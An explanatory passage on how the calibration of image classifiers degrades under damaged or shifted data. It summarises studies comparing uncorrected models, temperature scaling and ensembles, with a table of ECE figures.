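Most changes in real data are less extreme, but they can still invalidate a correction. In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) damaged test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of severity. The table gives the ECE in points across all the damaged versions. A quarter of them had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

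| Method | CIFAR-10: median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, fitted to undamaged pictures, helped much less on severely damaged ones. On advertising data with scrambled categories, it made calibration worse. Ensembles were the most reliable method overall, but they also failed on a harder test. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

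Newer models still have this problem. Some recent ImageNet classifiers can tolerate moderate image damage because they start out underconfident, but *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55 points for uncorrected ImageNet models on sketches of the same objects.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) give evidence that using a linear model does not prevent poor calibration. They trained softmax regressions on features from 16 fixed image encoders, 15 of them pretrained networks, to classify satellite and aerial pictures. On clear pictures, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was under 4 points. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, average accuracy fell to 34%. Average ECE rose to 40 points for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 24 points for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling fitted to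 clear pictures barely changed these errors.

On clear pictures, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. This benefit disappeared as the damage grew more severe, because many of the errors had high confidence. Choosing a different threshold can't solve the problem when the damage is severe, since the least confident predictions are no longer the ones most likely to be wrong.

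Tests on real changes in the data are somewhat more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with changes such as new medical scanners, different patient populations and new wildlife camera locations. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of them were the best calibrated.

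Adding a small number of unrelated pictures, such as close-ups of textures, to the data used for the correction also helped single models. This presumably makes the correction more cautious, which would explain why it sometimes worsened calibration on data like the original training set. For ensembles, the added pictures often worsened calibration on the changed data too.
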